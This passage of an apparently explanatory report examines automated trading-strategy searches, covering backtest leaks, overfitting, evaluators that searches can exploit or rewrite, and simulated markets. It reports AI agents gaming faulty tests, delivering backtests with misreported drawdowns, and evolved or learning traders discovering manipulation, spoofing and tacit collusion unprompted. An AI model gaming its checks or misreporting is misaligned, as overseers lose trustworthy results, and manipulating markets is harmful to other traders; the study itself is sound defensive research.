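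The price data raise a similar problem. Kvasiuk and colleagues attribute the unusually accurate forecasts to artificial patterns in their blended prices. A program can exploit such patterns in both the 2024 and 2025 data even though it could not trade on them in any real market. The original program used little more than three averages of recent returns, yet its Sharpe ratio in 2024 was 4.81, compared with 4.26 for the all-knowing stock analysts described earlier. Fast trading can produce higher ratios than yearly stock selection, but a ratio this high for such a simple program suggests that the simulator makes trading look too profitable. The impact estimate, by contrast, is deliberately cautious.

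### Smaller gains and shorter tests

*QuantEvolve* reports a more modest improvement in trading the stocks of six large American companies, including Apple and Nvidia. After 150 generations, its program had a Sharpe ratio of 1.52 over three held-out years, compared with 1.22 for the best of five conventional strategies. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio measured over three years is about 0.6, so a lead of 0.3 could easily be luck.

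A second test, on futures contracts tied to two American share indices, ran for 100 generations. The program from generation 20 did best on held-out data, but its ratio of 1.03 was barely above the 0.97 from holding one of the two contracts. Later generations added more complicated rules and did worse. The published results table stops at generation 20, so the held-out data may have influenced which program the paper presents.

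The fitness function in *QuantEvolve* penalises drawdowns only lightly. It adds the Sharpe ratio, a similar measure of performance against a benchmark, and the worst drawdown as a negative fraction. A program whose drawdown doubles from 20% to 40% can therefore keep the same score if its Sharpe ratio rises by 0.2.

Sharma and Shroff used much shorter tests. Their system trades anonymised stocks on five-minute prices, pays 0.1% per trade and closes each position after 50 minutes. An inner search writes trading programs and picks the one that does best on a training window. An outer search rewrites the inner search's instructions, scores the chosen program on the next stretch of data, which the paper calls the test window, and keeps the instructions that did best there. The test window is really part of the design window, because its results help to decide which instructions are kept. *EVOQUANT*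 (2026) also describes using out-of-sample results to help decide which programs advance.

The headline result in Sharma and Shroff is an annualised Sharpe ratio of 5.60 over 30 trading days, achieved by the best set of instructions after six rounds. The average for the whole population was 1.21. The standard error of an annualised ratio over 30 days is about √(252/30), or 2.9, so the best result is less than two standard errors above zero, even before allowing for selection. It is 1.5 standard errors above the population average, which is about the lead that the best of nine equally good candidates would have by luck alone. The paper describes its claims as selection-based "rather than reflective of average deployable performance".

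The 20-day test was also too short to show whether rewriting the instructions helped. The inner search by itself had a Sharpe ratio of 5.71, with a standard error of about 3.5. It earned less per day than the full system (0.10% against 0.31%) but had a smaller worst drawdown (0.42% against 1.59%).

The programs mentioned earlier that stopped trading came from the run without the outer search. They stayed inactive from generation 5 to generation 12, while the language model kept adding conditions to make them more robust. A search like this can easily favor inactivity, because the starting program lost 0.78% a day on average and a program that never trades loses nothing. Inactivity had satisfied the risk limits perfectly in Sharma and Shroff's preliminary trials, so they designed their fitness function partly to prevent inactivity.

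This failure was harmless because the programs held no positions while idle. A program that stopped responding while holding a large position would be more dangerous. The explanations that came with the code did not help reveal the problem, because they described each new condition as an improvement.

### Rewriting instructions between trading periods

These searches all finish before the winning program starts to trade. In *EvolveTrade* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the changes continue during the simulated trading period. A language model manages a portfolio of 15 large American stocks and cash. Every five trading days, a second call to the model reviews the recent decisions and their results, then rewrites the trading instructions. Each review produces one new version without comparing it with alternatives, so the method is closely related to automated refinement but not an example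 of it.

Kim and colleagues tested the system in six months, three with each of two language models, and averaged three runs per month. The system had the best return and Sharpe ratio among the language-model methods in three of the six months. In both April tests it did worse than an agent with fixed instructions. In April 2026 it earned 3.7% while the best fixed agent earned 11.6%, probably because the rewritten instructions led it to keep 40% of the portfolio in cash during a rising market. An equal split among the 15 stocks also did better than the system in three of the six months. Compounded over all six, the average returns come to about 11% for the system and 18% for the equal split, before trading costs.

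A single event can decide the result of a one-month test. On 24 January 2025, the evolving agent had 2.9% of its portfolio in Nvidia, and a fixed agent with the same tools had 10.7%. Nvidia fell 17% on the next trading day. The fixed agent lost 1.11% that day and the evolving agent lost 0.03%. That difference accounts for more than half of the gap between their January returns. The evolving agent held less Nvidia because of a rewritten rule about volatile stocks, so its smaller loss wasn't pure chance, but one well-timed fall is weak evidence that the rule is good.

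In the three months of 2025 that Kim and colleagues used for this comparison, daily rewriting produced a lower average return (0.2%) than rewriting every five days (1.8%). They suggest that daily updates react to noise. In the simulation, the agent trades at the same closing price it uses to make its decision. A separate calculation deducts trading costs of 0.1%, but the simulation does not account for slippage (getting a worse price than expected) or market impact.

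### Stock strategies that failed to pass

Gencay tested whether strategies found by a language model hold up once the owner counts every trial. The model proposed 100 strategies for large American stocks, building each from scratch with approved components and a hint such as "momentum" or "low volatility". The design window was 2017 to 2021 and the held-out window was 2022 to 2025. The search could not use future prices.

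Before running the search, Gencay tried three well-known strategies that each bought some stocks and bet against others based on their past returns or volatility. None came close to passing, even with only nine trials logged, and the estimated probability of backtest overfitting was 83%.

The language model's best strategy looked much more promising, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 in the design window. It bet against recent price moves and took trading volume into account. With 102 logged trials, the best Sharpe ratio expected from luck alone was 1.21, and the strategy's deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86, below the required 0.95. On held-out data its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18. It earned 4.7% in four years, while holding equal amounts of the available stocks earned 40.8%. Yet the estimated probability of overfitting had been only 1%, because the strategy kept its high rank among alternatives that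 mostly lost money.

Gencay then repeated the search five times with 18 trials each. All five runs settled on the same family of strategies, which trade when prices break out of their usual range, and all made money on held-out data, with returns of 26% to 33% and Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70. None passed, because their deflated Sharpe ratios were only 0.15 to 0.29. The five profitable runs are weaker evidence than five independent successes would be, because three of the winning strategies were nearly identical and together count for little more than one.

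Results were no better in a different market. Gencay ran a search on 39 funds that track shares, bonds, gold and other assets, and held out nine years of data. The best strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.37 in the search to −0.23 in the held-out years, when it lost 21%. This time there had been a clear warning, as the probability of overfitting was 80%. Portfolios with random weights made 23% over the same nine years, so even a profit on held-out data isn't evidence of skill.

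Gencay applied the same tests to a trading system that a person had written and used, and it also failed. On gold, it made 34% in the design window but lost 13% in the held-out years, when gold rose 257%. The system needed almost no correction for multiple trials, yet its rules still stopped working. Some of the apparent failure of automated search is therefore due to the difficulty of beating the market.

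These results can't rule out that some of the strategies were good. Over four years the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is 0.5, so a measured ratio must be about 1 to be clearly above zero. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 would reach that level only about one time in five. The main runs also used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and the strategies could use only prices and volumes, with no news or company accounts. A repeat with the newer Claude Sonnet 5 explored more varied ideas but did worse. Its best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.44 in the design window and lost 29% on held-out data. Stronger models with more information might do better.

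### Why the Bitcoin and stock results differ

Kvasiuk and colleagues conclude that their search made real discoveries, whereas Gencay found nothing that passed. Much of the difference comes from the task. The Bitcoin program already made money in its simulator, and the searches mostly improved how much it traded and at what price. Each change had a large and immediate effect on profit. The stock search had to find a profitable forecast from scratch in one of the most closely studied markets. When Kvasiuk and colleagues searched for better forecasts, their results were also much less reliable.

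The search methods also differed. The Bitcoin search built on its earlier successes for hundreds of generations, while the stock search started each strategy from scratch. Running each method on the other's data would show how much the search method matters.

The two experiments also have opposite weaknesses. Gencay's held-out test checks whether a Sharpe ratio is convincingly above zero. The Bitcoin winners would pass it easily, but so would the original program, whose Sharpe ratio of 3.82 is more than three standard errors above zero. No such test can detect that the simulator fills orders too generously. The stock experiment includes realistic trading costs and accounts for every trial, but its test periods are too short to reveal a modest advantage. The Bitcoin results are therefore good evidence that a search can improve a program within a given simulator, but poor evidence about real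 profits. The stock results show how easily a search can produce an impressive backtest that means little, but they don't show that automated searches never find anything.

### What backtests leave out about other traders

In the backtest, the winning order-placement program traded $10.3 billion of Bitcoin over 2024, or about $28 million a day. The simulator assumed a daily market volume of $2 billion. Other traders could notice and respond to trading on that scale, but the replayed prices don't include any response.

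The impact formula estimates how far the program's orders would move the price, but only to charge the cost to the program. The same movement would change the price for everyone else trading at that moment, and the backtest doesn't count their gains and losses. Every simulated purchase also needs a seller, and the price records don't show who that was or how the trade turned out for them.

For the same reason, a clean backtest says little about whether a program would manipulate a real market.

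Backtests also run one program at a time, so they can't show the danger of many owners selling at the same time. Gencay's five searches independently found the same family of strategies, but each backtest leaves out trades by programs from the other four searches.

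## When the test leaks or the search can alter it

The experiments described so far all rely on a backtest that gives a program only the information it would have had at the time. A backtest has *look-ahead leakage* if it lets a program use information that was not available at the moment of the simulated trade. Such a program can do very well on both the design window and the held-out window, then fail as soon as it trades for real.

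### How future information gets into the code

Leaks usually come from routine data handling. Fonseca (2026) lists some common ones in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*. Code may rescale each price using the average of the whole history, including years later than the date being tested. It may use a company's corrected accounts instead of the ones first reported, or attach a figure to the wrong date. It may also pick shares from a list of only companies that survived.

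Testing a trading program on companies chosen with hindsight can greatly inflate its returns, even if the code is flawless. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes a benchmark for language models that trade, built from 56 companies that are large today. Equal holdings of those companies returned 40.1% in 2020, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 returned 17.2%. An investor in early 2020 could not have known which companies would be on that list.

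News can cause a similar leak. Many backtests match headlines to prices by date, so the program can respond to a headline from 16:05 by buying at the 16:00 closing price. Using data from 2026, Wang tested a simple rule that bought a share for one day after good company news and bet against it after bad news. The rule gained 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.067% per trade when they were matched by publication time and trades were made at the next opening price. At $100,000 per trade, that is a profit of about $142,000 over 444 trades in the first backtest and a loss of about $31,000 over 458 trades in the second.

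The price at which the simulator fills orders also matters. When Wang gave trading agents the evening's headlines early but filled their orders at the next morning's open, their returns did not measurably change, because the opening price already reflected the news.

A language model can also leak test data from memory, which nobody can detect by reading the trading code. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, and its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25. A model with this kind of memory could write a rule that favours shares it has memorised as rising, and justify the rule plausibly. This is only a possibility, because the model's forecasts were no better when it was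 given the companies' real names.

An automated search makes a rare mistake likely because it tries so many versions. Suppose that one edit in 200 introduces a leak. A person who writes ten versions has a 5% chance of producing at least one leaking program, but a search through a thousand versions has a 99% chance. The leak raises the program's score, so the search keeps that program and builds on it. *AQuA* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the damage can spread further in systems that keep a record of past experiments. The software stores the leaking program as a success, and later proposals follow its example even if they don't copy its code.

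### The volume ratio in AQuA

Guo and colleagues describe a leak that got through their own system, AQuA. It uses language models to propose price forecasting methods, tests those methods, and uses the results to guide the next proposals. In an early version, one agent wrote the code for each new input to the forecast, and a second agent checked the code for look-ahead leakage.

The code for one proposed input divided the volume traded so far today by the current day's total, which nobody knows until the market closes. The input was meant to compare today's volume so far with a normal day's, which is sensible, and its description mentioned only past trading. The invented figures below show the effect of the error on two days with identical mornings. Volumes are in millions of shares, and the correct ratio divides by the average daily total over the previous 20 days, here 5 million.

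| Time | Volume so far, quiet day | Volume so far, busy day | Leaking ratio, quiet day | Leaking ratio, busy day | Correct ratio, quiet day | Correct ratio, busy day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 12:00 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 14:00 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 16:00 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 2.00 |

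At 10:00 nobody in the market can tell the two days apart, and the correct ratio is the same for both. The leaking ratio is already much lower on the busy day, because the day's total includes the afternoon's trading. Heavy trading often accompanies large price moves, so a low ratio in the morning suggests that a large move is coming. The ratio doesn't give the direction, but a forecasting model can combine it with inputs that do. In live trading, the day's total would not exist at 10:00. If the software used the volume so far instead, the ratio would be 1 all day and useless.

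The reviewing agent approved the code. According to Guo and colleagues, it considered what the ratio was meant to measure but did not trace which minutes of data the code read. The agent that wrote the code had missed the problem in the same way. Another version of the flaw appeared in a model that combined short and long time scales, where the daily figures included data from later the same day.

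The first sign of trouble was that the new input scored far above similar ones on held-out data. AQuA measures a forecast by its *information coefficient*, the correlation between the forecasts and the returns that follow. In the later experiments on American stocks, no single input based on price or volume exceeded about 0.03. The new input's advantage disappeared when the team re-split the evaluation data, which is surprising, since the same code should leak on any data. A person then audited the code and found the faulty total.

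This was a mistake. Nothing in the account suggests that the agent was trying to beat the test, and a human programmer could easily have chosen the wrong total. Somebody investigated and found the leak because it was large enough to look suspicious. Given the same score, a system that automatically deploys the top scorer would have started trading.

### Why statistical tests don't catch leaks

Gencay checked whether the usual corrections for luck would catch a leak, using an input that contained each stock's return for the following day. The search could not select this input, so Gencay put it into a separate program by hand as a deliberately extreme case. The program had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 on the design window and 51.5 on the held-out window, compared with 1.15 and 0.60 for equal holdings of the available stocks. The program also had a deflated Sharpe ratio of 1.00, the highest possible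 value, and passed the test for backtest overfitting.

Those tests estimate whether luck could explain a result, but this result came from a leak that gave the program the next day's returns in both windows. More historical data wouldn't have helped, because the code would have leaked there too. A trial in the live market would expose the problem, because the next day's returns don't exist yet, and with a leak this large a few days would be enough.

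Gencay suggests that anyone who sees a two-digit Sharpe ratio should suspect the data, but smaller leaks are harder to spot. Suppose a share rises or falls by 1% every day, and a leak lets a program pick the right direction 56% of the time. Its Sharpe ratio is about 1.9, which is good but believable. If the program is the best of 100 independent tries over five years, its deflated Sharpe ratio is about 0.96, just enough to pass. In live trading, without the leak, its true Sharpe ratio is zero before costs, but the owner would need about a year of results to be reasonably sure that something was wrong.

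### Changing the future to test the past

An owner can check for leaks by altering future data and seeing whether the information the program received earlier changes. Wang does this for language models that make trading decisions themselves rather than for programs refined by search, but a search would need the same kind of check. Wang's software picks a cut day, replaces every later price and headline with a random one, and replays the recorded run. Everything the agent saw up to the cut day must stay the same.

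To test the check, Wang planted four kinds of leak in four recorded runs from each of three years, for a total of 48 leaks. The check caught every leak in the 2020 and 2022 runs. In all four of the 2026 runs, it caught headlines dated three days too early but missed headlines matched by date, the next day's return, and headline times that were four hours early.

The agents made decisions every fifth trading day, but the software placed its cuts 30%, 55% and 80% of the way through each period. In 2026 none of them fell on a decision day. Suppose an agent makes decisions on days 60 and 65, and the cut falls on day 62. On day 60 the leak supplies the return for day 61, which the check has left unchanged because it comes before the cut. The check doesn't examine the day 65 decision because it comes after the cut. If cuts land at random in a five-day schedule, all three will miss the decision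 days about half the time. After Wang moved the cuts to decision days, the check caught all 48 leaks and raised no false alarms.

A gap like this does more harm inside a search. Among the programs that pass the check, those with an undetected leak will tend to score highest, so the search will favor them.

Fonseca argues that such tests can find leaks but cannot prove that a backtest has none, and proposes a proof instead. The idea comes from computer security, where *non-interference* means that secret inputs cannot affect public outputs. In a backtest, the secret input is future data and the public output is today's trade. If any two versions of history agree on everything available by any time t, a program without leaks must make the same decision at t in both.

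Wang's check tries this at three moments with random futures, while Fonseca's definition covers every moment and every possible future. No software can decide whether an arbitrary program meets that definition. To prove this, Fonseca constructs a program that uses a future value only if another computation eventually finishes. Deciding whether the program leaks would mean deciding whether the computation finishes, and no method can do that for all computations.

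The difficulty arises only if a program can use the values in its data to determine when other data become available. Fonseca argues that in most real backtests a fixed schedule determines this. For example, a closing price is available at the close, whatever the price is. When the schedule is fixed, a checker can trace every route from data to decision without running the program, in time roughly proportional to the program's length.

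On 53 example programs, 33 with leaks and 20 clean, the checker caught every leak. A test that altered future data at selected moments missed 18 leaks, and one that compared results across shifted time windows missed all 33. The checker also rejected 15 of the clean programs, because it does not interpret arithmetic. For example, it rejects a program that subtracts a future price from itself, even though the result is always zero. The examples were deliberately difficult, so these results don't show how often the methods would fail in ordinary use.

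A person might soon give up on a checker that rejects so much good work. Rejections matter less in an automated search, which can discard the rejected version and try another within a minute. The bigger obstacle is that the proof covers only programs written in Fonseca's formal language. To use it on an ordinary backtest, someone would have to translate the code, and the translation could contain mistakes.

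### Convincing reports about faulty backtests

In those tests, researchers supplied the backtest, but *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) had agents build their own. A language model played an investor who had a particular strategy in mind and revealed the details only when the agent asked. The agent had to find its own data, write a backtest that used no data from after a stated date, and deliver the results. Programs then inspected the files. Four coding agents and a language model without tools each attempted ten tasks three times, for 150 sessions in all.

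None of the 150 passed every essential check. The simulated investor was satisfied with 35 of them, but all 35 failed at least one check run by a program. In 15 of the 35, the agent had used data from after the permitted date or made trades before the signals meant to trigger them. In 29, it hadn't supplied the trades or prices needed to reconstruct its returns. One satisfied investor received a report with a worst drawdown of 18.96%, but the agent's own records showed 21.91%, above the investor's 20% limit.

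A language-model judge would have accepted 17 of those 35 sessions on the questions it graded. Its grades agreed closely with those of two human experts, but it was reading the conversation and the report, while the faults were in the files. The reviewing agent in AQuA made a similar mistake when it relied on what the code was supposed to do.

The failure of all 150 sessions overstates how bad the backtests were. Agents had five minutes per turn and ran out of time on 70% of turns, and nearly every session failed two strict completeness checks. Without those checks, two sessions would have passed. The 15 approved sessions with timing errors are more relevant here, although their agents were building a backtest on request, not running a search. A search that used one of those backtests as its fitness function would favor programs that benefit from its errors.

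Detailed feedback did help. An agent that kept a memory between attempts eventually passed all ten tasks, after a median of 34.5 sessions per task. This is encouraging for automatic checking, but the agent only had to avoid the errors that the checks look for.

### Approved operations and sealed data

After the volume-ratio failure, Guo and colleagues stopped relying on a second agent to catch leaks. In the redesigned AQuA, agents create new inputs by combining operations from an approved list instead of writing code. These operations include ranking shares against one another and measuring how much a price has varied over the past 20 days. Every operation across time uses only a window ending at the current moment, and every operation that compares shares uses only current values. Any combination of them therefore uses only past and present data, so an input calculated for 10:00 cannot include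 the whole day's volume.

People also fix the data, the windows and the scoring software before the search begins, and the agents cannot edit any of them. During the search, agents see scores only from the design window. In the part of AQuA that forecasts American stocks, the software scores the held-out years, 2021 to 2025, once the design is final. The resulting strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 2.50 in those years, or about 2.0 when every setting came strictly from earlier data. These results are simulated and assume a trading cost of 0.02%. The part that searches for cryptocurrency signals has no held-out result, only scores from the data that guided the search.

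Gencay uses a similar menu of approved parts and found that it also made the search more productive. All 60 proposals were invalid when a model wrote whole strategies without feedback on errors, but 99 of 100 were valid when it assembled them from the menu and received an error message after each bad step. Gencay considers an instruction to avoid look-ahead bias a weak safeguard, because the model can still use future data if the software supplies it. Such an instruction is even weaker in systems like AlgoEvolve, where the search can rewrite the prohibitions in its own prompt.

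Restricting programs to safe operations does not fix unsafe data. If a headline carries the wrong time, every program that uses it will leak. Gencay's American stocks were mostly companies that survived to the end of the period, which made the strategies look better than they should have, though none passed. Guo and colleagues admit that only the discipline of the people running AQuA keeps the held-out data separate, so someone with access could look at the results and start again. A person still sets AQuA's goals and supervises which results go forward, so it is not evidence that these safeguards work unattended.

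Restrictions also limit what a search can discover. The Bitcoin search made its largest simulated profit by rewriting how the program places orders, which a search restricted to a set of formulas for ranking shares could not have done.

### Searches that change their own scoring rule

Some searches revise the score as well as the programs. Li, Liu and Liu (2026) argue for this in *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity*, saying that a search with a fixed score will eventually exploit whatever the score fails to penalise. But a search that controls both can raise the score by loosening the standard instead of improving the programs. The 300-share rule from the earlier example made $12,000 with a worst drawdown of $4,500, so it scores $3,000 if the score is profit minus twice the drawdown. A search that can edit the score could remove the drawdown penalty and report $12,000 without changing any trades.

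Their system, Agora, is meant to prevent this by dividing the work. One language-model agent proposes formulas for ranking Chinese shares, another proposes measures for scoring the formulas, and several others review the results. The agents cannot read one another's conversations, and the software controls what passes between them. A new measure becomes permanent automatically if its scores correlate well enough with the formulas' Sharpe ratios on data from 2014 to 2019. Reviewers can also approve one on request. The final evaluator is a fixed backtest that no agent can edit. It uses data from 91 trading days in 2026, which are withheld from the system until the run ends.

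In 100 rounds, the scoring agent proposed 80 measures, and two became permanent. One favours formulas whose returns rise steadily from the lowest-ranked shares to the highest-ranked. The other penalises frequent trading and large losses relative to the market. Both are standard ideas in finance and made the score stricter. The reviewers approved the first measure at the scoring agent's request, but the measure's correlation with the Sharpe ratios later fell from 0.47 to 0.16, below the level required for automatic promotion.

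Agora's final strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.87 on the 2026 data, compared with −0.38 for a version that could not change its scoring measures. Because the data cover only 91 days, the 95% interval for the 1.87 ratio is wide, from about −2.1 to 6.1. Li and colleagues completed only one full run, which took about 60 hours. This is a serious limitation because a rival method's ratio ranged from −3.06 to 1.33 over three runs that differed only in their random starting points. The version with fixed measures is also a poor comparison because it ran for five rounds instead of 100.

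Li and colleagues didn't run a version in which one agent controls both the formulas and the score, so the experiment doesn't show that dividing the work kept the score from collapsing. They list that comparison as the most important missing test. The agents responsible for scoring also received rough labels such as "far above", based on results from 2020 to 2025, so only the 2026 data count as properly held out.

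Locking an evaluator prevents a search from changing it but leaves any existing errors in place. When Li and colleagues raised trading costs to five times the normal level, the strategy's annual return rose from 48.4% to 49.8%. They attribute the stability to similar amounts of trading in the shares the strategy bets on and the shares it bets against. But higher costs cannot make the same trades more profitable. The most likely explanation is that the backtest subtracts costs from the returns of the shares the strategy bets against, which turns those costs into a gain. At normal costs, this would add only a few percentage points a year, but a search that scored programs with this backtest would favour those that traded more often in the shares they bet against.

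### Programs that exploit a faulty test

A search can exploit an evaluator without being able to edit it. A well-known example from outside finance is the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Japanese company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. It combined language models with evolutionary search to write faster programs for graphics chips. Outside users soon found that some of the reported speed-ups were false. Sakana acknowledged that the search had found a fault in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check, and it revised its claims.

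As with a leak, a search can alter its test without any intent to deceive, because it keeps whatever raises the score. The trading experiments described so far include no reported case of a program disabling its own test, but a search could exploit faults in the simulators in milder ways. One such fault is the Bitcoin simulator's assumption, described earlier, that a brief dip in price fills a whole order.

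Language-model agents sometimes cheat more purposefully, for instance by looking for a test's answers instead of doing the task. Guo and colleagues cite research in which such agents exploited faulty tests and scoring systems. Even a low rate of cheating would matter more in a search than in a single task. If a model cheated in 1% of its proposals, a search through 990 versions would contain about ten cheating programs, and a faulty evaluator would rank them near the top.

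Restricting formulas to approved operations blocks the more drastic exploits, because such formulas cannot alter the evaluator's files or read answers from its memory. A formula can still score well by making trades whose costs the simulator underestimates.

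## Simulated markets: manipulation and collusion without instruction

A backtest replays recorded prices, so a program can't profit there by moving them. A search can reward a program for moving prices only in a live market or a simulator that contains other traders, where prices respond to orders. Even there, moving the price isn't always profitable. Suppose that every 100 shares bought raise the price by 10 cents and every 100 sold lower it by 10 cents. A program that buys 100 shares and then sells them breaks even before fees. But if other traders buy whenever the price has just risen, they push it up further after the program has bought, and the program can sell to them at a profit. Whether manipulation is profitable in a simulator therefore depends on how the designer made the other traders behave.

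### An evolved trader that manipulated prices

The most direct evidence about evolutionary search comes from *Does an Artificial Intelligence Perform Market Manipulation With Its Own Discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020). Mizuta, who works for the fund manager SPARX Asset Management, built an artificial market for a single asset. Its simulated investors base their orders on the asset's underlying value, recent price changes and chance. Mizuta then used a genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search, to look for the most profitable way to trade with them, but did not program it to manipulate the market.

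The search found a strategy that profited from its own effect on the price. Mizuta classed this as market manipulation and suggested requiring the builders of such systems to prevent it. When the algorithm learned from fixed prices instead, as in an ordinary backtest, it did not learn to manipulate the market. This comparison suggests that the manipulation arose because prices responded to the algorithm's trades.

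The single run Mizuta reports shows that evolutionary search can learn to manipulate a market without being instructed to, but not how often this happens. The simulated investors also follow price changes, which makes them easy to exploit, and real investors may be harder to mislead.

### Evolved traders on real currency prices

Dewhurst, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving ab initio trading strategies in heterogeneous environments*, also evolved traders in a simulated market, but they wanted to know whether the winners could make money on real prices. Each evolving trader was a small neural network with 383 adjustable numbers. Its inputs were changes in the price, in the volume of waiting orders and in its own holdings, and its output was an order to place. The other traders followed six fixed strategies, including chasing price trends, betting that prices would return to their average,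 and trading at random.

After 500 trading steps, the software drew 17 networks at random and ranked them by profit. Half the time it kept the most profitable network, and otherwise it kept a lower-ranked one. It then replaced the other 16 with randomly altered copies of the network it had kept. Dewhurst and colleagues ran 100 simulations. Each simulation repeated this process for 100 generations, with 24 markets in each.

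The networks lost money at first but dominated the market within about ten generations, while nearly every other kind of trader became poorer. Traders who bought below a fixed estimate of the asset's value and sold above it fell from the most profitable group to second from the bottom. Price moves also tended to build on one another. After ten generations of evolution, a price typically strayed about eight times as far over a period ten times as long, compared with about three times as far in a random walk.

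Both changes harmed others in the simulation, and neither was part of the fitness function. They may be larger than in a real market, because the losing traders kept using the same strategies and the new traders that replaced them every generation used them too. Dewhurst and colleagues did not examine whether the networks were manipulating prices or just trading well against predictable opponents.

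The test on real prices used the euro and the pound against the dollar. As a group, the networks from the tenth generation did only slightly better than random ones, and Dewhurst and colleagues put the probability that the evolved networks' average profit was really higher at 76%. They then took the five networks that had earned the most on the earlier years of data and tested them on later years. Those five made an average of about $0.27 per trading period, clearly above zero. Selecting networks on real prices seems to have mattered more than evolving them in the simulator.

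The test did not include trading costs. Each period contained 100,000 ten-second steps, so if a network traded one contract at every step, a cost of three millionths of a dollar per trade would have cancelled the average profit. Nobody had used the networks to trade with real money, and Dewhurst and colleagues call the difference between simulated and real trading "profound".

The weak results on real prices have at least two possible explanations. The simulated market may have been unrealistic, or the networks may have earned their simulated profits partly by moving prices, which is impossible when prices are read from a file. Dewhurst and colleagues worry that networks from later generations would simply exploit the simulator's structure.

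### Learning to place misleading orders

Most other research on this subject uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries an action, observes the reward and adjusts its estimate of the reward from that action. Unlike evolutionary search, this changes a single program's estimates without changing its code. Both methods improve a score by trial and error, so a result about one is a reason to test the other, but it isn't evidence that the other would behave the same way.

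Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023) studied market makers in *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*. A market maker constantly offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the difference between the two prices, but it also accumulates holdings it may not want. Other traders can see the waiting orders and use them to predict the price, so a market maker can sometimes get a trade it wants by placing orders that give a false impression of demand.

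Cartea and colleagues worked out the conditions under which a learning algorithm will learn to manipulate a market. The more willing the market maker is to carry unwanted holdings, the more often its algorithm manipulates. In their model, two market makers with learning algorithms could also learn to coordinate their manipulation. They compared the conditions with order data from the American exchange Nasdaq and concluded that the market was suitable for learning manipulation. The data don't show that any firm's algorithm had learned to do so.

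Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, trained a simple reinforcement learner to maximise profit in a market of simulated traders. It learned to place misleading orders, which were the most profitable strategy. Byrd had earlier written a manipulative trader by hand and used its behaviour to train a second program to recognise such orders. When Byrd used this second program to lower the learner's rewards, the learner stopped manipulating and still made money, though less than before.

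This is the most encouraging result in this part of the literature because the method needed examples of manipulation but no precise definition. The same approach could penalise manipulation in the fitness function of an evolutionary search, but the recogniser would then become part of the test. A search through thousands of versions might find manipulation that doesn't resemble the examples, just as searches exploit faults in a backtest.

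### A market with two informed traders

Tacit collusion needs at least two traders, unlike manipulation, which one trader can carry out alone. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) present the most detailed model of tacit collusion in financial trading in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. They examined whether reinforcement learners that cannot communicate would still learn to hold back from competing.

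In each period, a new asset trades once and then pays out its true value, v, like an option on its last day. There are four kinds of participants:

- Speculators know v before they trade. There are two of them in the basic version, and each tries to maximise its own profit.
- Noise traders buy or sell a random amount.
- *Information-insensitive investors* ignore news about the asset. They buy when the price is below its long-run average and sell when it is above, and a number called ξ measures how strongly they respond.
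- A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, y, but can't tell them apart. It sets the price p to keep the expected value of (y + z)² + θ(p − v)² as small as possible, where z is the order from the information-insensitive investors. The first part is the cost of being left with unwanted holdings, and the second is the cost of setting a wrong price, with a weight of θ.

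Suppose that the asset is worth $1 more than its long-run average. In the basic version of the model, each share the speculators buy raises the price by about 0.2 cents. If both buy heavily, they drive up the price they pay. The paper's formulas give these results:

| Speculators' behaviour | Shares bought by each | Price rise | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 167 | 67 cents | $56 |
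| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 125 | 50 cents | $62.50 |
| One holds back, the other takes advantage | 125 and 188 | 62.5 cents | $47 and $70 |

Holding back raises both profits by 12.5%, but each speculator could earn still more in that period if it alone stopped holding back. Two firms with an illegal agreement would face the same temptation. Their agreement can last if cheating is followed by enough periods of full competition. With these figures, cheating gains about $8 once and each later period of competition costs the cheater about $7, so two such periods are enough to make cheating unprofitable.

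### How the algorithms learn

Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with a standard method called *Q-learning*. Each algorithm keeps a table of estimates. An entry Q(s, x) is the estimated long-run profit from placing an order of size x in situation s. The situation consists of the current asset's value and the previous period's value and price. With 15 possible order sizes, the table has 46,500 entries. After each trade, the algorithm updates one of them:

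new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [π + ρ × best Q(s′)]

Here π is the profit just made, s′ is the new situation, and "best Q" is the highest estimate in the table for that situation. The constant α, normally 0.01, weights the latest experience, and ρ, normally 0.95, weights future profit. At first the algorithm mostly chooses orders at random, which is called exploration, but over time it increasingly picks the order with the highest estimate. It has no information about who else is trading or how the market maker sets prices.

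In every setting that Dou and colleagues tried, the algorithms came to trade less aggressively than competing traders would, and they did so in two quite different ways.

### Collusion by punishment

When there is little noise trading and many information-insensitive investors, the last price reveals what the other speculator did. For example, if the asset was worth $1 more than average and the price rose by 50 cents, both held back. If the price rose by 62.5 cents, at least one probably did not. The algorithms learn from experience, without reasoning this way, that small orders pay well after a moderate price move and that large orders are the better choice after a big one. This works like a threat, because if one algorithm trades too much, the price moves too far and both trade aggressively in the next period. Dou and colleagues call this a *price-trigger strategy*.

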